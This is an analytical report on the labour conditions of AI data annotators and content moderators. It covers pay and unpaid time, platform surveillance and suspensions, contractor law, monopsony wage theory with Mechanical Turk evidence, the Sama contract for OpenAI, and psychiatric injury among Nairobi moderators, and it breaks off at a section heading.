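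*From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) surveyed 30 annotators in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Venezuela between May and August 2025. Mushro, who is affiliated with a Spanish university and the annotation firm Sapien AI, recruited them through Mechanical Turk, the survey company Qualtrics, and WhatsApp and Signal groups, where respondents passed the questionnaire on to people they knew. Half said they were paid only sometimes or infrequently, and 71 per cent had two or more jobs. Women most often complained of low pay and the lack of benefits, followed by irregular work.

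These percentages need care, because Mushro gives the share of women as 68.8 per cent, which is impossible for a group of exactly 30. In a group of 30 or fewer, only 11 women out of 16 gives that figure, so perhaps half the sample answered the question. The survey did not produce an hourly wage. Its most useful pay figure is that suppliers can pay over three times as much for recordings of Spanish from Spain as for recordings of Spanish from Latin America.

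*Platform Extractivism*, a book by the sociologist Julián Posada published in October 2026, examines Venezuela's part in the industry. Hendrix (2026), in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, interviewed Posada about how the research began. A colleague had found an unexpected amount of web traffic from Venezuela to data-work platforms, which no one could explain. Posada, a Colombian who could interview people in Spanish, investigated this for a doctorate, doing the fieldwork online in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. Posada argues that platforms profit from economic crisis, since Venezuela's collapse pushed educated people into the work. The interviews are now five or six years old, so they are better evidence of how people came to depend on the platforms than of what the platforms pay today.

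### From a task price to an hourly wage

John, a British contractor interviewed by AlgorithmWatch, worked for Outlier before starting a PhD. Outlier offered $15 an hour, and over three months John did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. The calculation below uses those hours and assumes that the contractor gets $3 per task and that the platform expects each task to take 12 minutes, which also gives $15 an hour. In 36 hours the contractor can finish 180 tasks and earn $540.

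| What the calculation includes | Hours | Earnings | Effective hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks at the expected speed | 36 | $540 | $15.00 |
| Also 12 hours of unpaid training | 48 | $540 | $11.25 |
| Also tasks that take 15 minutes, not 12 | 57 | $540 | $9.47 |
| Also one task in 20 rejected without pay | 57 | $513 | $9.00 |

John's own hours account for the fall to $11.25. The last two rows are hypothetical, but neither assumption is extreme. More than half of the American respondents who had to meet estimated task times thought the estimates were often too short for accurate work.

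Unpaid waiting lowers the effective wage further. Two-thirds of the American respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26 per cent spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent were paid for time without tasks. Someone paid $15 an hour for 29 hours would effectively earn $13.59 an hour with three unpaid hours of waiting, and $11.76 with eight. A 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, which AlgorithmWatch quotes, found an average of 7.8 unpaid hours in a working week of 22.7. At that ratio, effective hourly pay is about a third below the advertised rate.

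It is debatable whether all waiting should count as work, since someone at home can cook or look after a child while a browser tab stays open, which a factory worker waiting for parts cannot do. But 85 per cent of the American respondents said that their employers expected them to be on call when no tasks were available, and a worker on Mechanical Turk described leaving the computer on overnight and starting work at 3 a.m. when a good job appeared. Training and qualification tests are more clearly work, since most of what they cover is useful only to the supplier. More than half of the respondents got no pay for tests, and 56 per cent of the contractors got none for training, compared with 10 per cent of full-time employees.

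Platforms can recruit far more people than they need because an idle contractor costs them almost nothing. The Vienna privacy group noyb puts Outlier's freelance workforce at more than 900,000. Outlier's general manager told AlgorithmWatch that tens of thousands had earned money there in the past year. The figures come from different dates and may count different things, but the gap is so wide that most registered contractors probably do little or no paid work.

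### Minimum wages and living wages

John's starting pay of $15 an hour was a few cents above the British minimum wage at the time, but well below it once training time is included. One Outlier contractor in Portugal estimated their effective pay at about $4 an hour, one in the United States at under $5, and one in Germany at $7. All three estimates are below the minimum wage in each country, though nobody checked them against time records. In the union survey, 22 Americans had calculated their effective pay, and 16 of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

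Outlier's own advertising is firmer evidence. AlgorithmWatch found British job advertisements that offered less than the legal minimum of £12.21 an hour and warned that pay could be even lower during training. Such offers are possible because minimum-wage law generally does not cover people who are genuinely self-employed. Scale AI workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving car division said they earned less than the legal minimum, according to a press investigation that Silva cites.

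Scale AI told Silva that its safeguards keep earnings on Remotasks at or above the local minimum wage. Appen said its new rates give every contributor at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. The companies and their critics may be calculating hourly pay differently. In John's case, a supplier that counts only the time its software records on tasks can truthfully report $15 an hour, while John counts every hour spent on the job and gets $11.25. Neither company's reply to Silva makes clear whether its calculation includes waiting, training and rejected work.

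A living wage is enough for a decent standard of living where the worker lives, and is usually well above the legal minimum. The main source of comparisons across platforms is Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. It scores platforms out of ten, with two points each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform can earn the second point under a heading only if it has earned the first. Fairwork (2025) assessed 16 platforms, including Mechanical Turk and Remotasks. Silva found that Fairwork had scored four of the 30 suppliers that the biggest technology companies use. All four scored below five. Two guaranteed the local minimum wage, but none guaranteed a living wage.

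The Oxford Internet Institute's *New Oxford report sheds light on labour malpractices* gives 2023 scores for comparison. Prolific, which many academics use to recruit research participants, scored five points, Appen three, Scale's Remotasks one and Mechanical Turk none.

Fairwork says its assessors award a point only on verifiable evidence, so a platform that treats people decently but documents little will score badly. Scale AI called the evaluation "overly subjective in key areas". That may be fair for categories such as management, but a guaranteed minimum wage is easy enough to document. These scoring problems are less likely to explain the researchers' other main finding, that crowdworkers in the Global South had worse conditions than those in the North even when they did the same tasks for the same client equally well.

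### How suppliers control people they do not employ

In the ordinary legal sense, a contractor sells a result and decides how to produce it. Outlier's terms of service fit that description, since contractors use their own equipment, choose their own hours and are not promised work. In practice, annotation platforms control the work closely, mainly through task prices, quality scores and the power to close accounts.

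If a task pays for five minutes, any extra time is unpaid, so workers have a reason to hurry even without a supervisor telling them to. A Telus rater described checking whether YouTube videos broke the rules for five minutes' pay each, even if a video ran for three hours. On Outlier, a contractor who runs over time can abandon the task or continue at a lower rate, and on some projects earns nothing if the final limit passes. One teacher with a PhD spent two hours reworking a document and could not find the last error before time ran out. Another contractor had two hours to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving and would have earned nothing if the attempt had failed. The platform shifts the risk of a badly designed or difficult task onto the worker.

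Suppliers use quality scores to stop workers from rushing. GIZ reports that workers often have to maintain 98 or 99 per cent accuracy, and that those who miss their targets can lose bonuses that make up 50 to 70 per cent of their pay. In the Philippines, some firms penalise whole teams when one member falls short, which leads colleagues to supervise one another.

Workers often don't know what the scores measure. Only 14 per cent of the American respondents found the standards they had to meet completely clear, and 87 per cent had received tasks they weren't adequately trained to do. An Outlier contractor with business expertise had answers marked down by someone without it. Managers discouraged an appeal and advised the contractor to raise the average by completing more good tasks. These conditions also harm the client. A third of those working to time estimates escalated or skipped tasks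 every week because they didn't have enough time, and one fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused three-quarters of the unusable work.

Suspension is the harshest sanction, because it takes away future income as well as the pay for one task. In the American survey, 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended, and 88 per cent of those received no pay while suspended. A contractor in India earned between $20 and $30 on Outlier, then got an email alleging a breach of policy and received none of the money. Outlier suspended an American contractor for three months and answered queries with what looked like an automatic template, until the contractor wrote to a manager, who got the account restored. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said that platforms justify their silence about suspensions as a way of stopping scammers.

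The platforms do have to deal with scammers. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training, advertised on social media with screenshots of Outlier's dashboard. A client that orders judgements from French lawyers has reason to care whether French lawyers are giving them. But the platforms have not justified keeping the money for work they have already accepted, or leaving people without an explanation or a way to appeal.

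Employees are subject to much of this control too. Many of the Telus and GlobalLogic raters in the American study were legally employees, and they also had strict time limits. The contractors object to working under similar discipline without the rights that normally come with it.

### The complaints against Scale AI

Identity checks and monitoring are now the subject of a legal dispute. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb alleges that Scale collects huge amounts of personal data and makes contractors go through invasive biometric checks to earn money. Each complaint represents one Outlier worker, according to Rijo (2026) in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*.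 The workers object to repeated face scans, unanswered requests to see their own data, and tracking tools on their devices from companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook.

Scale AI rejects the claims as unfounded and says it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. No regulator has ruled on the claims, but the published policies confirm part of the description. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examines Outlier's screen-monitoring notice of August 2026. On monitored projects, the software can capture the worker's screen about once a minute, including other tabs and private notifications. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single capture.

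Contributors may refuse monitoring, but then cannot do paid work on the projects that require it. Scale's legal basis for using this tool is "legitimate interests" rather than consent, so it must weigh its needs against the rights of the people it monitors. The company says that monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' secrets and ensures accurate payment, and that contributors switch on the recording themselves. The complaints will test whether those purposes require advertising trackers on a work site. That seems doubtful, since a tracker that sends page details to Facebook has no obvious use in verifying who is working.

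### Why people stay

Many annotators want to keep these jobs, but on better terms. In the American survey 34 per cent reported a disability, and several interviewees said they could not manage a conventional workplace. One had caught COVID three times in an on-campus job, with worse lasting symptoms each time, and saw remote rating as the safer choice. A mother in Pennsylvania worked while her daughter napped because she could not afford childcare. Workers also valued the colleagues they met online. Despite the flexible hours, only three of the 42 respondents who answered a question about disability accommodations had one.

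Mira Wallis, a migration researcher at Humboldt University in Berlin, told AlgorithmWatch about a woman who listed the difficulties of platform work but said she still knew she was free. Wallis thinks flexibility has become a compromise people make when public support for carers is poor. Mushro is more sceptical and writes of a flexibility paradox. María, a mother in Caracas, can work only when tasks are available. She logs in at 4 a.m. because they may be gone a quarter of an hour later, and then keeps checking the dashboard between caring for a child and an elderly parent.

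Scale AI responds that contributors choose when and how much they work, and Outlier presents itself as a low-commitment way to earn extra income. That is a reasonable description for people with a salary elsewhere, such as most of the Outlier contractors Oxford Economics surveyed, because they can manage when no tasks are available. It fits badly for people who depend on annotation for their living, and 45 per cent of the union's respondents had no other job.

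### Who answers the questionnaires

A union that recruits through its own networks will hear from people who have a grievance or know other workers who do. If people who have lost access to work were three times as likely as others to fill in the union's questionnaire, a true suspension rate of 13 per cent would show up as 31 per cent, the figure that AWU-CWA and TechEquity report. Their sample also leans towards workers at Google's suppliers, where the Alphabet Workers Union is active. It is weak evidence about doctors or lawyers on expert marketplaces, who can earn much higher rates.

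Answers about hourly pay are probably less skewed by who responds than answers about mistreatment, because a rater at Telus earns the Telus rate whether or not they join a union. Still, people on low rates may be keener to reply.

Samples from the companies can mislead in the opposite direction. Oxford Economics surveyed people who were active on Outlier, which leaves out anyone who had given up or whom Scale had permanently suspended. Its respondents were also describing a platform that controlled their access to work. Journalists have a similar problem. AlgorithmWatch's reporters contacted more than 200 data workers, and about a quarter gave them an in-depth interview. A random sample of everyone who had opened an account in a given year, including those who left, would settle many of these disputes, but only the suppliers have the lists needed to draw it.

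The best-supported findings so far are those where workers' accounts agree with a company's own documents. Outlier's advertisements, terms of service and monitoring notice confirm that it pays lower rates for training, guarantees no work and withholds pay. The share of workers affected by each practice is uncertain.

### Contractor status and the law

American law gives contractors no minimum wage, overtime pay or compensation for injury at work. Courts decide who is a contractor by looking at the facts of the relationship rather than the label in the contract, and California's test is among the strictest. A company there must generally show that the worker is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and has an independent trade. An annotation company looks likely to have difficulty showing that annotators work outside its usual business, though a platform can argue that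 it only connects buyers with sellers. Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued Scale AI in San Francisco in December 2024, alleging misclassification, unpaid training and a promise of $25 an hour that the company only partly kept.

The EU has gone further with its 2024 Platform Work Directive, which requires member states to presume that platform workers are employees when the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. A worker could cite timers, quality scores and automatic suspension as evidence. The directive also limits management by algorithm for the self-employed. Platforms must explain their automated systems, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The directive covers online work performed in the EU even when the platform is based elsewhere, so it could help an Outlier contractor in Lisbon but not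 one in Nairobi.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so courts have had almost no chance to apply it to annotators. The presumption also doesn't automatically make anyone an employee, because someone has to invoke it and the platform can contest it.

Protection is weaker in most of the countries that supply the lowest-paid labour. Latin America has no comparable framework, according to Mushro. Experts consulted by the Aapti Institute for GIZ described widespread misclassification in South Asia, while in Kenya some firms set fixed-term contracts to expire just before workers would qualify for regular employment benefits. A presumption of employment would not solve the Kenyan workers' problem, because they already have a form of employment contract.

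The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, has been negotiating binding standards for platform work. In June 2025, delegates from its 187 member states left questions about misclassification and the use of workers' data for the 2026 session. In 2026, Silva still described the standards as in development. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and a government that competes for outsourcing contracts may be slow to ratify.

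Annotators have also begun to organise. In Kenya they founded the Data Labelers Association, a counterpart to the moderators' union there. Organising is harder for crowdworkers, who have no shared workplace and often sign agreements not to discuss their work. Even when workers win better pay, the gains may not last. In 2023, American raters who worked on Google projects through Appen won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour with help from the Alphabet Workers Union. The following year Google ended its contract with Appen, saying it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers.

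## Buyers' power to set wages

Economists have a more precise version of the price test for exploitation. Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) used "exploitation" to mean paying workers less than the value of what they add. Joan Robinson's *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933) developed the theory and popularised the word "monopsony" for a market with a single buyer. Economists now say a buyer has monopsony power whenever it can cut pay without losing all its workers.

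In this sense, exploitation means paying workers less than their marginal revenue product (MRP), which is what one more hour of work brings in. A supplier exploits an annotator who earns $10 for an hour that brings in $15, but not one who earns $2 for an hour that brings in $2, however poor that person is.

### From elasticity to wage

The size of the gap depends on how readily workers leave. Labour-supply elasticity, e, is the percentage change in the work a buyer can get when it changes its pay by 1 per cent. Here it refers to a single buyer, because workers can switch buyers more easily than they can stop working altogether.

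Suppose a supplier employs 100 annotators at $10 an hour, and e is 2. To attract one more annotator, it has to raise pay by half a per cent, to $10.05. It must pay everyone the new rate, so its hourly wage bill goes from $1,000 to $1,015.05. The extra annotator costs the supplier about $15 an hour but is paid about $10. The supplier therefore stops hiring once another annotator would bring in less than $15, and the wage settles at about two-thirds of what the last annotator brings in.

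In general, one more hour costs the buyer the wage, w, plus the rise it must give on the hours it already buys. From the definition of elasticity, that rise comes to w/e. A buyer that maximises profit hires until the last hour brings in exactly what it costs:

MRP = w + w/e

So w = MRP × e/(1 + e), and the gap as a share of the wage, (MRP − w)/w, is 1/e.

| Elasticity | Work lost after a 1 per cent pay cut | Wage as a share of MRP | Gap as a share of the wage |
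|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 per cent | 9 per cent | 1,000 per cent |
| 2 | 2 per cent | 67 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 10 | 10 per cent | 91 per cent | 10 per cent |

The derivation assumes that the buyer pays everyone the same rate. If the supplier could pay $10.05 to the new annotator alone, it would have no reason to stop hiring so early.

A firm can have desperate workers but little monopsony power. If thousands of unemployed people would take a labelling job at $2 an hour, the firm can hire as many as it likes without raising pay. The supply of labour to the firm is then very elastic, and there is almost no exploitation by the economists' measure.

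The theory does help critics on remedies. If the law set a minimum of $12 an hour for the supplier with 100 annotators, an extra annotator would cost $12, because everyone would already be earning that much. The supplier could then profitably hire people whose work brings in between $12 and $15, so a moderate minimum wage can raise both pay and employment. A minimum above what the work brings in would still eliminate jobs, and a supplier might move the work to another country.

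### Experiments on Mechanical Turk

*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) tested how much power clients have to set wages on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Two kinds of evidence both gave labour supply elasticities of around 0.1, which is low and indicates considerable power. The site looks like a place where buyers should have little power, because it has many clients, lists their tasks in one place and lets workers switch between them in a few clicks. In 2004 the economist Peter Kuhn doubted that employers' wage-setting power was a serious constraint for most firms, and expected information technology to make it even less of one.

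The first kind came from listings of real tasks between 2014 and 2017. The researchers used an existing tracker, then wrote their own program, which copied the listings every 30 minutes and later every 10, until Amazon blocked it. This gave them about 645,000 batches of tasks, with the pay for each batch and the time it took to disappear (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018, working-paper version). If workers respond strongly to pay, better-paid batches should disappear much sooner. In the raw data they lasted longer, perhaps because clients pay more for tedious or difficult tasks.

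To deal with this, the team trained a model to predict each batch's pay and duration from its description, size, time limit and other features. Batches that paid more than predicted also filled slightly sooner. Pay 10 per cent above the prediction went with a posting about 0.8 per cent shorter than predicted, which implies an elasticity of 0.08. Separate estimates for three periods ranged from 0.04 to 0.17.

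This method could still mislead if workers care about something that the listings don't show. The second kind of evidence avoids this problem because it comes from five experiments in which researchers set pay at random. In three of them, the researchers first posted a simple task and asked the people who did it whether they wanted to hear about future work. They then randomly divided those who said yes into groups and showed each group the same new task at a different rate, which the other groups couldn't see.

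In one experiment, 1,800 workers could classify an Amazon review as positive or negative for three, four or five cents. Of the 600 people offered each rate, 357 accepted at three cents, 351 at four and 371 at five, so raising pay by two-thirds attracted only 14 more people. Another experiment asked workers to think of uses for a brick. Just over half agreed to do it for nothing, 58 per cent for five cents and 69 per cent for 25 cents. Pooling all three experiments gave an elasticity of 0.06.

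The other two experiments took people who had finished a small job and offered them more of the same work at a random rate of pay. In one, workers transcribed Tagalog translations of Adam Smith, and the elasticity was about 0.23. In the other, they tagged records of enslaved people in the 1850 US census, and the elasticity was about 0.05. The precision-weighted average across all five experiments was 0.14.

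Dube and colleagues concluded that workers receive less than 20 per cent of their productivity if clients use all their power. The simple formula gives only 12 per cent at an elasticity of 0.14. Their model gives a higher share because it adds together two elasticities, one for the payment that attracts workers to a job and one for the payment that keeps them.

The researchers suggest that clients have this power because tasks vary so much in length, in how enjoyable they are and in how reliably the client pays, and workers can't sort them by real hourly wage. A worker who has found a tolerable task may reasonably stay with it instead of searching for one that pays a cent more. Dube and colleagues point out that Amazon could make better-paid work easier to find, but they think it may have little reason to if clients would leave the platform more readily than workers.

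### How much an elasticity of 0.1 can tell us

The elasticity shows how low a client could profitably set pay. Workers on Mechanical Turk would receive 9 per cent of what they produce only if clients set pay that low. The studies do not show whether clients do so, because none of them measured what the work was worth to the client.

Even as a measure of power, the estimate is probably exaggerated. It describes one-off decisions about tasks worth a few cents, where a worker has little to gain by refusing. Someone choosing a job for the next year will compare offers more carefully. A client that underpays for months will also lose regular workers and get bad reviews on sites such as Turkopticon, where workers rate clients. An experiment lasting a few days won't capture much of this.

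*Monopsony in Labor Markets* (Sokolova and Sorensen, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 1,320 estimates from 53 studies, covering many kinds of work. Studies that measured directly how labour supply responds to pay found lower elasticities than studies that inferred the response from how pay varies with the number of workers. The Mechanical Turk estimates are direct, so they may be on the low side.

The formula also becomes implausible for large changes in pay. With a constant elasticity of 0.1, it implies that a client that cut its rate from $1 to 10 cents would keep 79 per cent of its workers. It also implies that nobody would work for nothing, yet 68 of the 131 people offered no pay for the brick task did it anyway. An elasticity estimated from offers of three to five cents is not a safe guide to offers of 50 cents, let alone to office salaries.

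Dube and colleagues' *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018), however, considers a client that isn't in a hurry. If workers turn down its low offer, it can leave the task up until someone accepts, so a refusal does it little harm. The gap for a patient client is therefore larger than 1/e. A company collecting training data for next year's model might be this patient, but one with a release next week wouldn't be.

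Clients may also choose not to use all their power, because better pay can attract better workers. Herbst (2026) found this effect in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, an experiment in which online data-entry workers chose between a piece rate and a randomly set hourly wage. Raising the hourly offer by 10 per cent raised the average productivity of those who accepted it by 0.95 per cent. Adding this effect to the formula at an elasticity of 0.1 raises the most profitable wage from 9 to about 18 per cent of the marginal revenue product. This rough calculation combines two different groups of workers, but it suggests that concern for quality would narrow the gap between the wage and the marginal revenue product without closing it.

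Herbst's experiment also offers a more benign explanation for piece rates. Output was about 9 per cent lower under hourly pay, so clients have a reason to prefer piece rates even if they have no power over wages. But Herbst estimates that 55 per cent of workers would give up some expected earnings for a fixed hourly wage rather than bear the risk of piece rates.

Clients may not think very hard about pay. *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu, 2019) found that wages cluster at round figures, including in online markets, and that imprecise choices by employers seemed to explain this better than workers' preference for round numbers. A buyer with monopsony power loses little profit by setting pay imprecisely. At a labour supply elasticity of 0.1, a client that paid twice the most profitable rate would earn only about 3.5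 per cent less from the work. However, the Mechanical Turk working paper cites an earlier version of this research as a sign that clients do use their power fully. Some buyers deliberately refrain from using it fully, such as the Russell Sage Foundation, which set a minimum wage for the crowdwork it funds.

This evidence covers only small tasks on one website, and the data end in 2017. No comparable experiment covers annotators in an outsourcing firm's office or lawyers on an expert marketplace. For annotators in offices, the best evidence is one of the few contract prices that have become public.

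### One hour under the OpenAI contract

Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing firm Sama to label violent and sexual text, and used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. Perrigo had internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 per hour of work, and the labellers took home between about $1.32 and $2 per hour, or 11 to 16 per cent of that rate.

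CBS's *60 Minutes* later obtained documents showing the same rate of $12.50 an hour. Rev's transcript, *Training AI Takes a Heavy Toll on Kenyans*, gives workers' pay as $2 an hour before tax. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* puts the contract at $200,000, enough to buy 16,000 hours of labelling at $12.50 an hour, but Sama withdrew eight months early.

Sama told Perrigo that the $12.50 covered all the project's costs, including infrastructure and the pay and benefits of labellers, quality analysts and team leaders. That is a fair point, since lead firms pay outsourcing firms partly for supervision. But Sama did not say how much each item cost, so an outsider cannot work out the labellers' marginal revenue product.

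If Sama's other costs had not risen with the hours worked, an extra hour of labelling would have brought in $12.50. A wage of $2 would then imply an elasticity of 0.19, close to the Mechanical Turk estimates. If each extra hour also required $8 of supervision, checking and equipment, it would have brought in $4.50 after those costs, and the elasticity would be 0.8. If those costs were $10, the elasticity would be 4, and the labeller would be getting 80 per cent of the marginal revenue product. The contract price is therefore compatible with either severe or slight underpayment by Sama.

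This calculation should include only costs that rise with each extra hour of labelling. If Sama would have rented the office anyway, the rent doesn't make an extra hour less valuable. Sama still has to cover the rent, which helps to explain why it charged $12.50, but on the economists' definition the rent doesn't narrow the gap between wage and product.

If several equally capable firms had bid hard for the job, competition should have pushed the price down towards Sama's costs. A price six to nine times take-home pay therefore suggests either that Sama's other costs were high or that OpenAI didn't shop around much. A small, urgent contract for unpleasant work might well go to the first suitable supplier.

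BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023) reports that Sama also defended its wages. The company told the news site Quartz that it paid between $210 and $323 a month, which it said was more than double the Kenyan minimum wage and well above a living wage. Over 20 nine-hour shifts, that is between $1.17 and $1.79 an hour, much the same as the figures in TIME, so the two sides mostly disagree about what to compare the pay with. Kenya has no single minimum wage, and TIME used the minimum for receptionists in Nairobi, which was $1.52 an hour.

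Sama added that a comparable American wage would be $30 to $45 an hour, about 25 times its own rates. American prices are higher than Kenyan prices, but nowhere near 25 times as high. The comparison makes more sense if Sama meant that its workers ranked as high among Kenyan earners as someone on $30 an hour does among Americans. That may be true, and it would explain why people wanted the jobs, but it has no bearing on whether Sama or OpenAI could have paid more.

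Sama has raised pay since then. Fairwork (2025) recorded 22 changes or commitments at the company, including salary increases and revised overtime policies. It still gave Sama three points out of ten for 2024/25 because it found too little evidence that the company met many of Fairwork's standards.

### Pay as the price of scarce skill

Sama's labellers took home $2 an hour or less. Marketplaces that recruit professionals for data work now advertise rates of $100 to $400 an hour, 50 to 200 times as much. One explanation is that the wage reflects how hard it is to find someone who can do the task. Millions of people can tell whether a paragraph describes violence, but far fewer can find the mistake in a chatbot's reading of a tax treaty.

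*No Last Mile* (2026), by Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, models this formally. They treat people's corrections, ratings and tests as a stock of knowledge that makes AI more reliable. This knowledge goes out of date as software, circumstances and standards change, so companies have to keep replenishing it. They estimate that in the long run 5 to 7 per cent of all labour would go into this work, even as AI improves.

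In the model, a worker's wage is the price of a type of task multiplied by the worker's skill at it, and people choose the type that pays them most. The price is high where AI is weak and improvement is valuable. Few people have the skills for such tasks, so those who do earn a premium. Simple labelling earns no premium, and its pay stays near what unskilled workers could earn elsewhere in the world. The model therefore predicts roughly the current pay gap between Nairobi and the expert marketplaces, even without any abuse of power by buyers.

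Ansari and colleagues assume that buyers don't underpay workers. In their model, either buyers compete for workers or a platform passes on the full value of the work, so the wage equals the marginal value product. The model can explain why a lawyer earns more than a labeller, but it can't show that either is paid what their work is worth. Workers with scarce skills can also face buyers with monopsony power. A lawyer paid $400 for an hour of judgements that bring in $2,000 is very well paid and, by Robinson's definition, exploited.

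The model also suggests that the true gap could be larger than a contract price implies, because a company can reuse a good label many times. A label's value is the extra output it produces in its first year, divided by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the label goes out of date. Suppose an hour of labelling adds $3 of output in the first year and the interest rate is 10 per cent. The hour is worth $5 if the labels lose half their usefulness each year, and $10 if they lose only a fifth. A lead firm may therefore gain much more from an hour of work than it pays the supplier, though it can't know precisely how much when it signs the contract.

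Ali Ansari, the paper's first author, has a commercial interest in this research. He runs micro1, a company that recruits experts to evaluate and train AI systems, and micro1 benefits if lead firms believe that expert judgement is scarce and that they will always need it. Two of his co-authors, Esposito and Zhang (2026), argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that AI tests increasingly depend on a small group of elite experts. Their evidence for a pay premium is micro1's own data on more than a thousand credentialed professionals.

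The premium is probably real, because lead firms have no reason to pay a lawyer $400 an hour if a cheaper person could do the work. But micro1's records cover people it chose to recruit, and advertised rates leave out unpaid tests and time between projects. Assessing exploitation in the economists' sense would also require data on what clients paid for each hour.

The two explanations imply different responses to a pay cut. If experts can easily sell their time elsewhere, a marketplace that lowers its rate by 10 per cent should lose a large share of them, and the gap between their pay and the value of what they produce should be small. If most of them stay, the marketplace has power to set their wages too. A high salary elsewhere probably makes it easier to leave, so the lowest-paid workers would face the widest gap as well as the lowest wage. Marketplaces and crowdwork platforms change their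 rates and can see who stops working, so they could check this from their own records.

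## Injury and legal responsibility in content moderation

Former Facebook moderators in Nairobi complain about their pay, but their main claim is that the work made them ill and that Meta should be held responsible. Meta replies that it never employed them. The outcome matters well beyond Kenya because companies in many countries buy moderation through outsourcing firms.

### A moderator's shift

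TIME magazine reported in 2022 that managers at the Nairobi centre Sama ran for Facebook expected moderators to decide on each item in about 50 seconds, even when a video was longer. At that speed, an eight-hour shift without breaks contains 576 decisions. Moderators also have accuracy targets, and they may miss the part of a video that breaks the rules if they skip through it. Watching the whole video puts them behind schedule and exposes them to the worst of it.

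The Nairobi moderators told the court that they spent hours on end watching videos of child abuse and of women being killed, the Associated Press (2026) reports. One Ethiopian woman told the German international broadcaster DW (*Kenya*, 2023) that she saw dismembered bodies and people burning alive, and that "there's no warning". Moderators often review posts in their own languages, so those from a country at war can end up watching footage of that war. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes a former university teacher, called Wabe in the article, who saw friends' faces in the posts within weeks of starting.

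Moderators usually sign confidentiality agreements. Lead firms have reasons for wanting these agreements, since the posts belong to users and people who know the detailed rules can evade them more easily. But a moderator who takes the agreement literally can't tell a spouse or friend what is causing the nightmares.

Sama says it offered unlimited mental health support, but the moderators say they had too little access to counsellors. Both could be true if using the support meant missing a target. A 2019 article in The Verge reported that workers at one American site that moderated for Facebook had nine minutes of "wellness time" a day. Distrust of counsellors is another difficulty. Marché Arends interviewed a Sama data worker called Grace for *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (2026). Grace trained Meta's AI systems rather than moderating Facebook, but used the same kind of on-site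 counselling and complained that the counsellors spent their lunch breaks with top management.

### Evidence of psychological injury

In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed psychiatric reports on 144 of them with the Kenyan employment court. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had examined the 144, who volunteered from among 185 claimants. According to The Guardian, Kanyanya diagnosed all of them with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), generalised anxiety and major depression. In 81 per cent of cases the PTSD symptoms were severe or extremely severe, mostly at least a year after the person had left the job.

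Under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, seeing terrible events through electronic media qualifies as trauma for a PTSD diagnosis only if the person sees them as part of their work.

The reports are good evidence that these claimants are ill, but weaker evidence about how often moderation makes people ill. Everyone Kanyanya examined was suing and knew that a diagnosis would help. Those who volunteered were probably worse off than those who didn't. Nobody had examined them before they took the job, and some came from countries with recent wars. By the time they were examined, all had lost their jobs and many had lost their work permits, which could easily cause depression and anxiety. Job loss is a less convincing explanation for PTSD, because symptoms such as flashbacks relate to particular traumatic events.

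Selection alone is unlikely to explain so many diagnoses. About 260 moderators worked at the hub when Sama closed it, according to NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the "true employer" of 260 moderators*. If all 144 came from that group and nobody else in it had PTSD, 55 per cent of the workforce would have the condition. If half of the diagnoses were also wrong, the share would still be 28 per cent. The World Health Organization estimates that 3.9 per cent of people worldwide have had PTSD at some point in their lives.

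Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University (2024) surveyed 213 moderators about their psychological distress, secondary trauma (trauma from other people's suffering) and well-being. More than a quarter had moderate to severe distress. The more often moderators saw distressing content, the more distress and secondary trauma they reported, though the link was weaker for those with supportive colleagues. The survey had no comparison group of people in other jobs. Comparing heavily and lightly exposed moderators partly makes up for this, but distressed moderators may remember seeing more distressing content, and the worst affected may already have quit.

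In Nairobi, Sama also employed annotators who labelled street scenes and household objects. They were the obvious comparison group for its moderators, since Sama recruited both from much the same labour market. A researcher who tested both groups at hiring and again a year later could have separated the effect of violent content from the effects of night work, targets and insecure contracts. No published study seems to have done this, and Sama can no longer host one.

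Inexpensive changes to review software may prevent some of the harm. Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishan of Google (2019) showed reviewers images in greyscale during their normal work and measured their mood before and after with a standard scale. Greyscale significantly reduced the emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with. Meta says its reviewers can blur images, mute sound and watch in black and white. In outsourced moderation, the lead firm usually owns the review software and so decides whether it includes these tools.

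### The firm that sets the pace and the firm that employs

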